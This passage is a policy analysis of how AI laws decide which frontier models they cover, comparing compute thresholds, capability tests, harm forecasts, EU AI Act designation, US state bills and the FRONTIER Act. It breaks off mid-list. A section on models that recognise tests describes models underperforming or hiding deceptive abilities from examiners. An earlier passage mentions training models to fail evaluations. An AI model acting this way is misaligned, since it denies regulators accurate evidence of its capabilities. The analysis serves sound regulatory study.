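Training records are all the evidence a compute threshold needs. For a conventional model, a rule of thumb puts the total at about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations,

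or about half the usual American cut-off of 10^26. A developer can do this sum before training starts, which makes compute the most predictable of the four triggers. The institute also considers compute difficult to manipulate, but given Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubts about what to include in the total, that is true only if the law settles the counting rules.

A developer who can predict whether a model will cross a compute threshold can stop training just short of it. More often, a threshold fails without anybody trying to evade it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given skill halved every year, a skill that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and the law would no longer cover it.

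Numerical cut-offs can also become too broad. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and the Institute for Law & AI describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years afterwards.

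Successive versions of SB 1047 used different methods to keep the threshold current. The May 2024 version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model did in 2024. The final version replaced this performance test with the $100 million cost test. The institute points out that the performance test widened the bill to catch capable models that needed little compute, while the cost test narrowed it, so that large models would fall outside the bill as computing became cheaper.

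Congress could let an agency update the definition, but it would have to do so expressly. The institute illustrates the risk of relying on an implied power with a dispute over "small electric motors". Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for them, and in 2010 the department defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won in 2011 under *Chevron*, but it would probably have a harder time after *Loper Bright*. Even an express power may be too narrow. An agency authorized to change the threshold number of training operations might not be able to switch to a different measure if training compute stopped mattering. The pesticide law is more flexible because it defines a pest to include any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one (Van Arsdale and Frazier, *Defining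 “Frontier AI”*, 2023).

### Measured capabilities

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included a definition based on capability. It covered large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This was sensible because users sometimes find ways around safeguards, and anyone who steals a model can remove them.

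A trigger that names a capability relies on test results, which depend heavily on how the tester runs the test. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, over 20 attempts and more than 99% over 100. A rule that doesn't specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed therefore leaves the outcome to the tester. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a general description of the capability suits a statute, while specific criteria may fit better in a regulation, which an agency can update more easily.

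A capability trigger stays accurate when training becomes more efficient. But a model's capabilities usually can't be measured until after training, so the trigger can govern release more easily than development. A developer may spend heavily on a model before learning that the stricter regime applies to it. Publishing the tests would help, since developers could run them on partly trained versions. But developers could also train a model to do badly on those tests, or split the work between a model that finds flaws and another that writes the attack code, neither of which would meet the definition alone. A rule that covered groups of models working together would make it harder to avoid designation by splitting the work.

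Some dangers are much easier to measure than others. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another proposed federal framework, which would have had the Commerce Department's testing centre develop evaluation methods later, together with the firms it was evaluating. The Institute objected that there are no agreed methods for evaluating cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The objection is weaker for hacking than for loss of control, where researchers have not agreed on what a test would need to show.

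### Forecasts of harm

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must plan for such risks, but a compute threshold determines which models the law covers. Congress could instead let a regulator designate any model that creates a material risk of such an incident.

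The regulator would then need to estimate a probability. Engineers in high-risk industries do this by breaking an accident into steps and estimating how likely each one is. For a cyberattack, the steps might be that an attacker gets access to the model, attempts something ambitious, gets past the defenders and causes more than $1 billion in damage. If each step has a 30% chance given the previous steps, the overall probability is about 0.8%. At 50% it is about 6%, and at 70% about 24%. Experts who disagree moderately about each step could therefore disagree about the overall probability by a factor of about thirty, and the word "material" leaves unclear which of these figures is high enough.

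A statute could specify the probability of harm that triggers designation. The Centre for Future Generations found that government agencies commonly define acceptable levels of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. But aviation regulators can draw on decades of accidents and component failures, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Even if the statute set a precise limit, an AI regulator could only estimate very imprecisely whether a capability exceeded it.

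Designation also depends on whether the law counts expected harm or only disasters. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the response to each fixed in advance. A 1% chance of a $1 billion loss has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10 million, so a pure expected-cost scale would treat them alike, but a trigger limited to catastrophes would ignore the certain loss. A trigger based on single incidents could also miss a model that helped criminals carry out 10,000 ransomware attacks costing $200,000 each, because no single attack would come near the limit even though the total would be $2 billion.

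Developers would find this trigger hard to predict, and they would have a strong incentive to hire forecasters who produced low estimates. But it would let a regulator leave out a very capable model that posed little danger. A forecast of harm is probably more useful in the statute, as a guide to which capabilities are serious enough to matter, than as something the regulator must prove about each model.

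### Lists of factors

With a list of factors, a regulator can consider almost any relevant evidence, and no single item decides the result. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act contains such a list, which includes a model's size, benchmark results and number of users. A list of factors is the hardest trigger to evade, because a developer that trains a smaller model still has to explain its test results. The regulator would also want some of the changes a developer might make to escape designation, such as adding safeguards or limiting the release.

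If the seven factors are unweighted, developers cannot tell in advance how the regulator will weigh them. Courts would require the regulator to explain its decisions, but it could write a plausible explanation for most of them. A rule for combining the factors would help. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposes tiers based on how many of three traits a system is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one would need safety audits before deployment, and a system strong in two would also need to be registered before training. Developers could easily follow the counting, but somebody would still have to decide what "strong" means.

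A list could also include how well anyone understands the model, which the Institute for Law & AI calls an epistemic element. Models would enter the category because their capabilities were unknown and leave it once regulators were familiar with them. US chemical law does something similar by treating "new" substances separately. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) makes a similar case for compulsory government testing of "frontier-defining" models, whose capabilities may be novel. Novelty is a good reason to make a developer test a model but a weaker reason to restrict it, because a new model can be harmless.

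### One model under all four triggers

Suppose the model described above, which has 200 billion parameters and was trained with 4.8 × 10^25 operations, can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks without human help.

A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would miss a model that has a dangerous skill but was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would catch that model, along with every other model in that range, many of which would have no comparable skill.

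A capability trigger would apply as soon as somebody ran the right test. But if the law required testing and reporting only from developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, the regulator might not learn of this model until after an attack.

The forecast is uncertain. A loss above $1 billion is plausible, since the White House estimated the damage from NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017, at about $10 billion. More than 50 deaths would be harder to predict with confidence. The developer would argue that defenders could use the same skill to find and repair flaws first, and the regulator would have to estimate how quickly they would.

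A regulator applying a list of factors could designate the model because of its test results, even though the model took relatively little compute and might have few users. The regulator could probably also defend a decision not to designate it.

Definitions that governments and legislators have actually written give equally mixed results:

| Definition | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim test: more than 10^26 operations | No |
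| Executive Order 14110, main test: strong performance at dangerous tasks | Yes |
| SB 1047, May 2024: more than 10^26 operations, or similar general performance | Only if it also does well on general benchmarks |
| SB 1047, final version: more than 10^26 operations and $100 million | No |
| EU AI Act: presumption above 10^25 operations | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| Executive Order 14409: classified cyber threshold | Unknown to the public |

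The May 2024 wording would have fit this danger poorly because it was based on general performance, so a specialist hacking model could have fallen outside it.

These results support combining the triggers. A low compute or spending threshold would trigger testing duties, and a measured capability would trigger designation. The regulator would also need the power to demand a test from developers below the threshold when it had credible evidence of danger, such as an incident or a finding by outside researchers.

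### The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration's order, published in the Federal Register, bases designation on a model's cyber capabilities. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing those capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order does not allow this section of the order to be used to create a compulsory licence.

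The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through it with staff from leading technology companies. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

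By 9 September a coalition from the left and right was asking the administration to publish the framework, and Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration has since added other demands. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

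A secret threshold may be harder to tolerate if something depends on it, and critics with quite different politics think the programme works as a licensing system in practice. They include the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote. They point to the export controls on Anthropic's models and to OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which the company widened only after the administration approved. Both episodes came before the framework was final, so they are better evidence of how officials act without an agreed threshold than of how the framework works. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the news site Transformer, called the Anthropic decision arbitrary and said it had apparently followed a report from Amazon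 about a way around the model's safeguards, without a formal testing process.

If Congress attached binding duties to a classified threshold, developers could challenge the threshold for lack of fair notice. The Constitution's due process guarantee requires the government to make clear what the law demands before punishing anyone. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two broadcasters because the agency had tightened its indecency policy after the programmes aired. Van Arsdale and Frazier note that an agency's definition must be concrete enough to give notice to the people it regulates. The government would find it very hard to defend a penalty for releasing a model above a threshold the developer could not have known.

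The legal problem is smaller if duties begin only after the regulator has notified the developer, because then nobody is punished for guessing wrong. Courts also accept some secrecy about evidence. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind-farm projects near a naval site had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind the order, but not the classified evidence. Individual notice would still leave developers unable to plan, and those the government had briefed would have an advantage over the rest.

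The government has reason to keep its test problems secret. If it published them, developers could train models on them, and attackers would learn which techniques worry officials most. Universities publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the examination questions secret for a similar reason. An AI regulator could publicly describe the capability and the level of success that trigger designation, keep the test problems classified, and give any developer that asked a written result for its own model.

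### Published hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026 that names no sponsor, would make much more of the standard public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together write a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would then test whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

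The proposal takes its model from two systems that work differently: the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by comparing the amount of radioactive material on site with published limits. This resembles a compute threshold, except that physicists can calculate the radiation dose a given release would cause. Biosafety levels depend more on judgement. Laboratories choose among four sets of precautions by considering how a microbe spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists and what work they plan to do. AI hazard levels would have to work more like biosafety levels, because no formula predicts harm from the number of training operations. The comparison is still imperfect, since biologists usually have records of past infections.

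Developers could read a hazard scale before training a model, unlike a single secret threshold. Having several levels would also let duties increase gradually, so a small difference in test scores would not decide whether a model is unrestricted or prohibited. A scale also avoids part of the forecasting problem, because a hazard level can describe what a model could do without an estimate of how many people will try to use it that way.

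The six-month deadline looks optimistic for everything except perhaps hacking. The Institute for Security and Technology thought it would take several years to develop the evaluation methods and train the assessors needed for the framework it reviewed. The proposal also does not specify who would assign a model to a level or how a developer could contest the decision. Legislators would need to settle both questions before a statute could use the levels as a trigger.

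### Models that recognise tests

Hazard levels and capability triggers both depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. That assumption is becoming weaker. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, partly because models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave more cautiously than usual or show less skill than it has.

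This affects negative results far more than positive ones. A model that breaks into a test system has the skill, whatever it believed about its situation, but if it fails, the regulator cannot be sure whether it was unable to succeed or held back. The problem is worse for tendencies than for skills. Executive Order 14110 listed the ability to evade human control through deception among its dangerous capabilities, and a model that was good at this might also be good at hiding it from an examiner.

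A statute could let the regulator designate a model when a test finds a dangerous capability, without treating a negative result as proof of safety. The regulator would also need to use evidence beyond formal tests, such as incident reports and records of how the model behaved when the developer's staff used it. Developers might object that this makes it impossible to prove a model safe. The statute could meet much of that objection by requiring some positive evidence of danger, so that the regulator couldn't designate a model merely because it doubted a negative result.

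### Once anyone can download the capability

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. If a closed model acquired the example's hacking skill in January, people could expect to download an open-weight model with similar skill by July or August. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite agency estimates that making a rule takes six months to more than four years, with averages of 1.5 years at the Transportation Department and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. A designation made by ordinary rulemaking would therefore often come after the capability had spread.

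At that point, designating the original closed model would achieve little. Attackers would switch to the open one, and the law would burden the company best able to watch for misuse and cut off suspicious customers. A regulator could instead designate the capability, as the United States has controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class. But a stricter regime needs someone to carry out its duties, and no single operator controls a model stored on thousands of private computers.

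Before release, the obvious person is the developer, because publishing the weights is the one step that nobody can reverse. The White House framework, as Dahlkamp and colleagues describe it, instead exempts open-weight models. They note that these models did not yet match the top American products. But the gap is only six to seven months, so that reason for the exemption cannot last long for any particular capability. The exemption would also let a company avoid government review by publishing its model's weights.

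Lawmakers would make a mistake if they defined danger only by comparison with the leading models. The Center for American Progress describes frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, which it acknowledges is a moving benchmark. An open model that reached in autumn the level that was dangerous in spring would fall outside that description if the leading models had since improved, even though the software it could attack might be just as vulnerable. A trigger should therefore be a fixed level of capability, which the regulator can raise once defenders have caught up.

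After release, the regulator could place duties on companies that host the model for others, such as checking who their customers are. It could also lift restrictions on closed models that no longer added much to what attackers could download, and concentrate on the next capability. None of this would bind a developer that published its weights from abroad, and Chinese companies make some of the leading open models. American cloud providers would still have to comply, which would slow attackers who lacked the hardware to run a large model themselves.

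## Powers to change which AI models a law covers

Any trigger based on training compute or measured skill will eventually need changing, and a statute has to specify who may change it. The EU's AI Act has the most developed arrangement now in force. The European Commission can add individual models to the stricter regime on its own, and it can change the general criteria if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. American regulators get much less power. California's may only advise the legislature, and under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) an agency could narrow the law's coverage but not widen it.

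### How a model enters the European regime

The EU AI Act applies a stricter regime to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The companies that put these models on the EU market, which the Act calls "providers", must assess and reduce large-scale risks, in addition to meeting the documentation duties that apply to all general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, but according to European Commission guidance, the underlying test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

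The guidance settles some of the counting disputes that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. Developers must count the compute they use to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible, but they can leave out the compute used to train the model that generated it. The Commission also treats all versions that a provider builds from the same large pre-training run as one model. A provider therefore can't leave the regime by releasing an update under a new name, and the Commission doesn't have to act again for each release.

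The rules are weaker when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. A company that does so takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and uses another 5 × 10^24 to make it better at hacking, it has used only a sixth of the original compute. The firm would normally have no duties as a provider, even if the extra training is what made the model dangerous. The Commission accepts that few modifications now meet the guide, but expects more to do so as developers use more compute on them.

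Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before a large pre-training run begins. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before anyone can test it.

With its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide, and the stricter duties apply unless and until it accepts the provider's arguments. Arguments based on safeguards will generally fail, because in the Commission's view safeguards reduce a risk that the model still presents.

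A provider can instead offer evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. As the leading models improve, it therefore becomes easier for a provider to argue that a model with a fixed level of hacking skill should fall outside the regime. The Commission could still refuse, since the decision under Article 52 depends on whether the model presents systemic risks and not merely on how it ranks.

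### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also bring a model below 10^25 operations into the regime by designating it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets the panel send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The designation clause in Article 52 refers only to the first of these grounds, though the second seems more relevant to designation. This makes little practical difference, because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

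The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission does not have to designate the model in response to an alert. After informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, it may use its investigative powers.

Those powers may be the most useful thing about an alert. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's evaluators can demand access to the model's weights and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation for comparable material.

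When it considers a designation, the Commission must take into account the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training, or a substitute such as estimated cost, time or energy;
- the types of input and output, for example text or biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
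- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The first three describe how the developer built the model. They will usually count against designating a small model, so evidence about its capabilities has to outweigh them. The list includes reach because the Commission may designate a model based on an *impact* equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are not. A popular chatbot could therefore qualify without unusual capabilities, which makes this a much broader idea of danger than any in the American bills.

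Suppose a general-purpose model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations is as good as the best models at finding software flaws but well behind them at everything else. The Commission could argue that equivalence in one dangerous field is enough, and the annex's mention of biological sequences gives this argument some support. The developer would answer that the Act compares models as a whole. The EU's courts have not yet ruled on this, and their ruling would largely decide whether the power works against smaller models that are dangerous in only one field.

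The power covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes a system that only designs proteins, even if that system is dangerous. The definition also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased prototype. The Commission limits this exclusion somewhat by treating internal use as a release if that use is essential to a product or service for customers in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there.

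A designation has no expiry date. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence has to go to court, because an error in the original decision does not count as a new reason.

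Providers also have fewer procedural guarantees when they face designation than when they face a fine. The 2026 implementing regulation gives a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings in writing and access to the Commission's file, but it covers only evaluations and fines. A company facing designation would have to rely on the general right to be heard in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is enforceable but leaves the length and form of the hearing largely to the Commission.

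### Use of the power so far

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model yet. Neither *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), issued shortly before enforcement began on 2 August, nor *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission, 25 November) mentions a designated model or a qualified alert. This is not conclusive, but both announcements were obvious occasions to mention a designation, and Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models with systemic risk.

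The panel has had little time. The Commission appointed its members in June, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. So far, the panel has helped gather evidence about companies already under scrutiny. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about every time their models had breached containment, and whether the EU was affected.

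The low threshold also makes designation less necessary. The largest developers' leading models exceed 10^25 operations, so the stricter rules apply to them automatically. The Commission needs its discretionary power only for an efficient model below the threshold, or for a model whose developer failed to notify the Commission. Europe therefore has a detailed design that others can copy, but no record yet of how well it works.

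### Changing the European criteria

A designation affects one model. The Commission adopts a delegated act to change the rules for all models, and three of its powers affect the Act's scope.

Article 51 requires the Commission to raise or lower the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Article 52 lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII. Article 7 concerns a separate part of the Act, the list of high-risk *uses* of AI in areas such as hiring and policing. The Commission must review this list every year, but it can add a use only within the eight areas that the legislature chose, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Covering a dangerous use outside those areas would require a new law, because the legislature treated the choice of areas as an essential matter and the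 addition of uses within them as a non-essential one.

Article 97 sets the conditions for all three powers. Once the Commission notifies a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. The act takes effect sooner if both confirm that they won't object. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force survive. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends.

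An objection is hard to organise because the EU treaties require a majority of all members in the Parliament, including those who stay away, and a qualified majority in the Council. Absences and abstentions therefore help the Commission. The Parliament and the Council also cannot object to individual designations, so neither could stop the Commission from designating a particular model.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, left Articles 7, 51, 52 and 90 and Annex XIII unchanged when it took effect on 27 July. It restated Article 97 to include two new delegated powers, neither of which can bring a model under stricter rules. One lets the Commission reduce duties for AI in products where other EU safety laws already give equivalent protection. The other concerns the codes that classify the inspection bodies' areas of competence. The Omnibus also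 postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, so a use that the Commission added under Article 7 now would not trigger those duties until then.

The Omnibus is also evidence of how fast a legislature can move. Legislators used it to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission could not have added this ban by delegated act, because it has no such power over the Act's list of prohibited practices. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the Parliament and the Council adopted it the following July, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Even if the Commission had held the power, using it might have saved little time, because a delegated act needs months of drafting and expert consultation and then an objection period of three to six months. This weakens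 the argument that legislatures are too slow, at least when politicians already agree about a harm and a suitable bill is already moving.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and leaves any change to the legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature a report recommending whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

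The law also favours definitions based on compute and revenue over those based on measured capabilities. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also follow a definition in federal law as far as this is consistent with the state law's purposes. If Congress chose a threshold that can only rise, California's advisers would have a reason to recommend the same.

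The vetoed SB 1047 would have delegated far more. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation and could have raised or lowered it, but the $100 million cost test would have stayed in the statute. The agency therefore could not have covered models that fell below the cost test, including the efficient models for which a flexible law is most needed.

New York's legislature tried to cover some of those models in the definition itself. The RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025, covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training on a frontier model's outputs, if that cost more than $5 million. Such a definition can take in new models without a regulator's decision, but it depends on how the developer made the model, so a small model with an original design would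 not meet it. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

Illinois's SB 315 also regulates large frontier developers. By default in Illinois, New York and California, an agency's general authority to write rules implementing a statute does not let it change a number in that statute. Regulators could clarify which training runs count towards 10^26 operations, for example, but they would need express authority to lower the figure to 10^25. An agency's position is much easier when the statute uses a vague word instead of a number, as the small-motors dispute shows.

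### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. As introduced, section 3(f) of the bill expressly allows the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, to "increase" the compute threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation. The Under Secretary may also increase the financial thresholds for two classes of developer, but section 3(f) does not allow any of these thresholds to be lowered. A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

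At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase must go through notice and comment. It takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final version is published and applies only to obligations that arise after that. If notice and comment takes a year, developers would wait about 18 months from the proposal. That delay does little harm when the change relieves companies of duties, but it would matter far more if Congress allowed decreases on the same timetable.

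The bill's standard for setting the thresholds fits badly with this one-way power. The Under Secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could not lawfully do so even if tests showed that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could now do what had worried Congress at 10^26.

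The bill's other definitions also make it hard to cover dangerous models trained with less compute. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier developer's frontier model, and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model below that threshold therefore cannot present a catastrophic risk in the bill's sense, whatever its capabilities. A large developer's safety framework must apply to each of its frontier models, so a company with duties for its biggest model could still leave out a small and dangerous one. Emergency orders under section 8 would have the same gap to the extent that they depend on an "imminent catastrophic risk", because that term relies on the same definition.

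A smaller model can exceed the compute threshold through further training, because the bill adds the operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) and other substantial modifications to those used in the original run. The hacking model from the earlier example, trained with 4.8 × 10^25 operations, would become a frontier model after slightly more than 5.2 × 10^25 further operations. This rule covers a model that its developer has heavily reworked, but it doesn't address one that is dangerous because its developer trained it efficiently.

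A one-way power, which allows increases but not decreases, has some advantages. Small companies and their investors would know that an agency could not suddenly bring them under the law, and only Congress could impose duties on new parties. Increases may also be necessary, as they were for the supercomputer controls of the 1990s. But the nondelegation doctrine probably does not require ruling out decreases, because the bill's standard gives the agency at least as much guidance as the clean-air standard in *Whitman* and would apply equally well to decreases.

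A power that can only relieve companies also attracts pressure from only one side. Covered developers could ask for an increase every two years, but the Under Secretary could not extend the law to an efficient model if someone brought evidence that it was dangerous. The statutory standard offers some protection, because a court could set aside an increase that exempted models the agency's own record showed to be dangerous.

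Replacing "increase" with "change" would solve only part of the problem, because a lower threshold would also cover harmless models. Congress would need to let the Under Secretary designate an individual model based on evidence of its capabilities, and Congress would need to define catastrophic risk without reference to 10^26 operations. Representative Lori Trahan's revision of November 2026 would solve the whole problem only if it dealt with both the definitions and the power that only allows increases to the threshold.

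### Who decides, and how quickly

These laws and bills use three types of updating power. A regulator may decide alone, decide subject to a veto by elected politicians, or only recommend a change.

| Type of power | Example | Can it widen coverage? | Minimum wait | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator decides | EU designation of one model | Yes | None fixed | Courts, and reassessment after six months |
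| Regulator decides | FRONTIER Act thresholds | No | Notice and comment, then 180 days | Courts |
| Regulator decides subject to veto | EU delegated acts | Yes | Three months, unless Parliament and Council both agree sooner | Parliament or Council |
| Regulator recommends | California's SB 53 | Only if the legislature acts | The time it takes to pass a bill | Legislature and governor |

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 researchers prove that a general-purpose model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations can help a novice to disable a power grid. The Commission could designate the model as soon as it had assembled the evidence and heard the provider. Lowering the threshold for all models would require a delegated act. If the Commission spent six months preparing one, the change could take effect in November 2027 at the earliest, unless the Parliament and the Council granted a waiver. In California,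 the department's next annual report would be due by 1 January 2028. If the legislature then passed an ordinary bill that year, the change would take effect on 1 January 2029, nearly two years after the discovery. The legislature could move faster by acting before the report or by passing an urgency bill with a two-thirds vote. Under section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, the model would never be covered.

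Accountability matters as well as speed, and a recommendation keeps the decision with people whom voters can remove. But a legislature can ignore the advice without explaining itself, and inaction is easy to overlook. California could improve its system with little effort by requiring a committee to hold a hearing on each report or to state publicly why it rejected a recommendation.

With a veto, inaction allows a change instead of blocking it. Politicians can stop a bad decision without agreeing on a replacement. But the AI Act has the same waiting period for urgent changes as for routine ones. Some other EU laws have an urgency procedure, in which a delegated act applies at once and the Parliament or the Council can object afterwards. The AI Act has no such procedure, so the Commission must respond to a sudden danger by designating models individually or by persuading both institutions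 to waive the waiting period.

Congress cannot copy the European veto because of *INS v. Chadha*. The nearest American equivalent is the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which generally delays major rules for at least 60 days and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting any rule. The president must sign the rejection, or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. Presidents seldom approve the rejection of their own administration's rules, so this check works mainly when a new president and a sympathetic Congress take over soon after the agency has acted.

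When a regulator decides alone, courts are the main protection, and they can review some decisions better than others. A judge can examine the evidence about one named model fairly readily, but would find it much harder to say that a threshold of 10^25 is unreasonable and one of 3 × 10^25 is reasonable. A mistaken threshold also affects a whole industry rather than one company and its customers. These differences support the European approach, in which the regulator can designate a single model by itself but can change the general criteria only if elected institutions do not object. An American statute could approximate this by letting the designation of a single model take effect immediately and delaying changes to the general thresholds long enough for Congress to respond.

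## Temporary designation and the record of drug scheduling

A regulator that can designate something at once will sometimes act on weak evidence. A time limit reduces the harm from those mistakes, because the designation ends unless the regulator can justify keeping it. US drug law has worked this way since 1984. *Scheduling Actions* (2025), a dated list of decisions by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), shows that the agency had temporarily controlled 131 named substances and one whole class of substances by 17 November 2025. DEA dropped only three after further review.

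### Two routes into Schedule I

The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest, and people may lawfully handle its drugs only for federally approved research. Fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, is in Schedule II because doctors use it.

Before it can schedule a drug permanently, the DEA must get a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, lists the eight factors that officials consider:

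- the drug's potential for abuse;
- its pharmacological effects;
- the state of scientific knowledge about it;
- the history and current pattern of abuse;
- the scope, duration and significance of abuse;
- the risk to public health;
- the risk of dependence;
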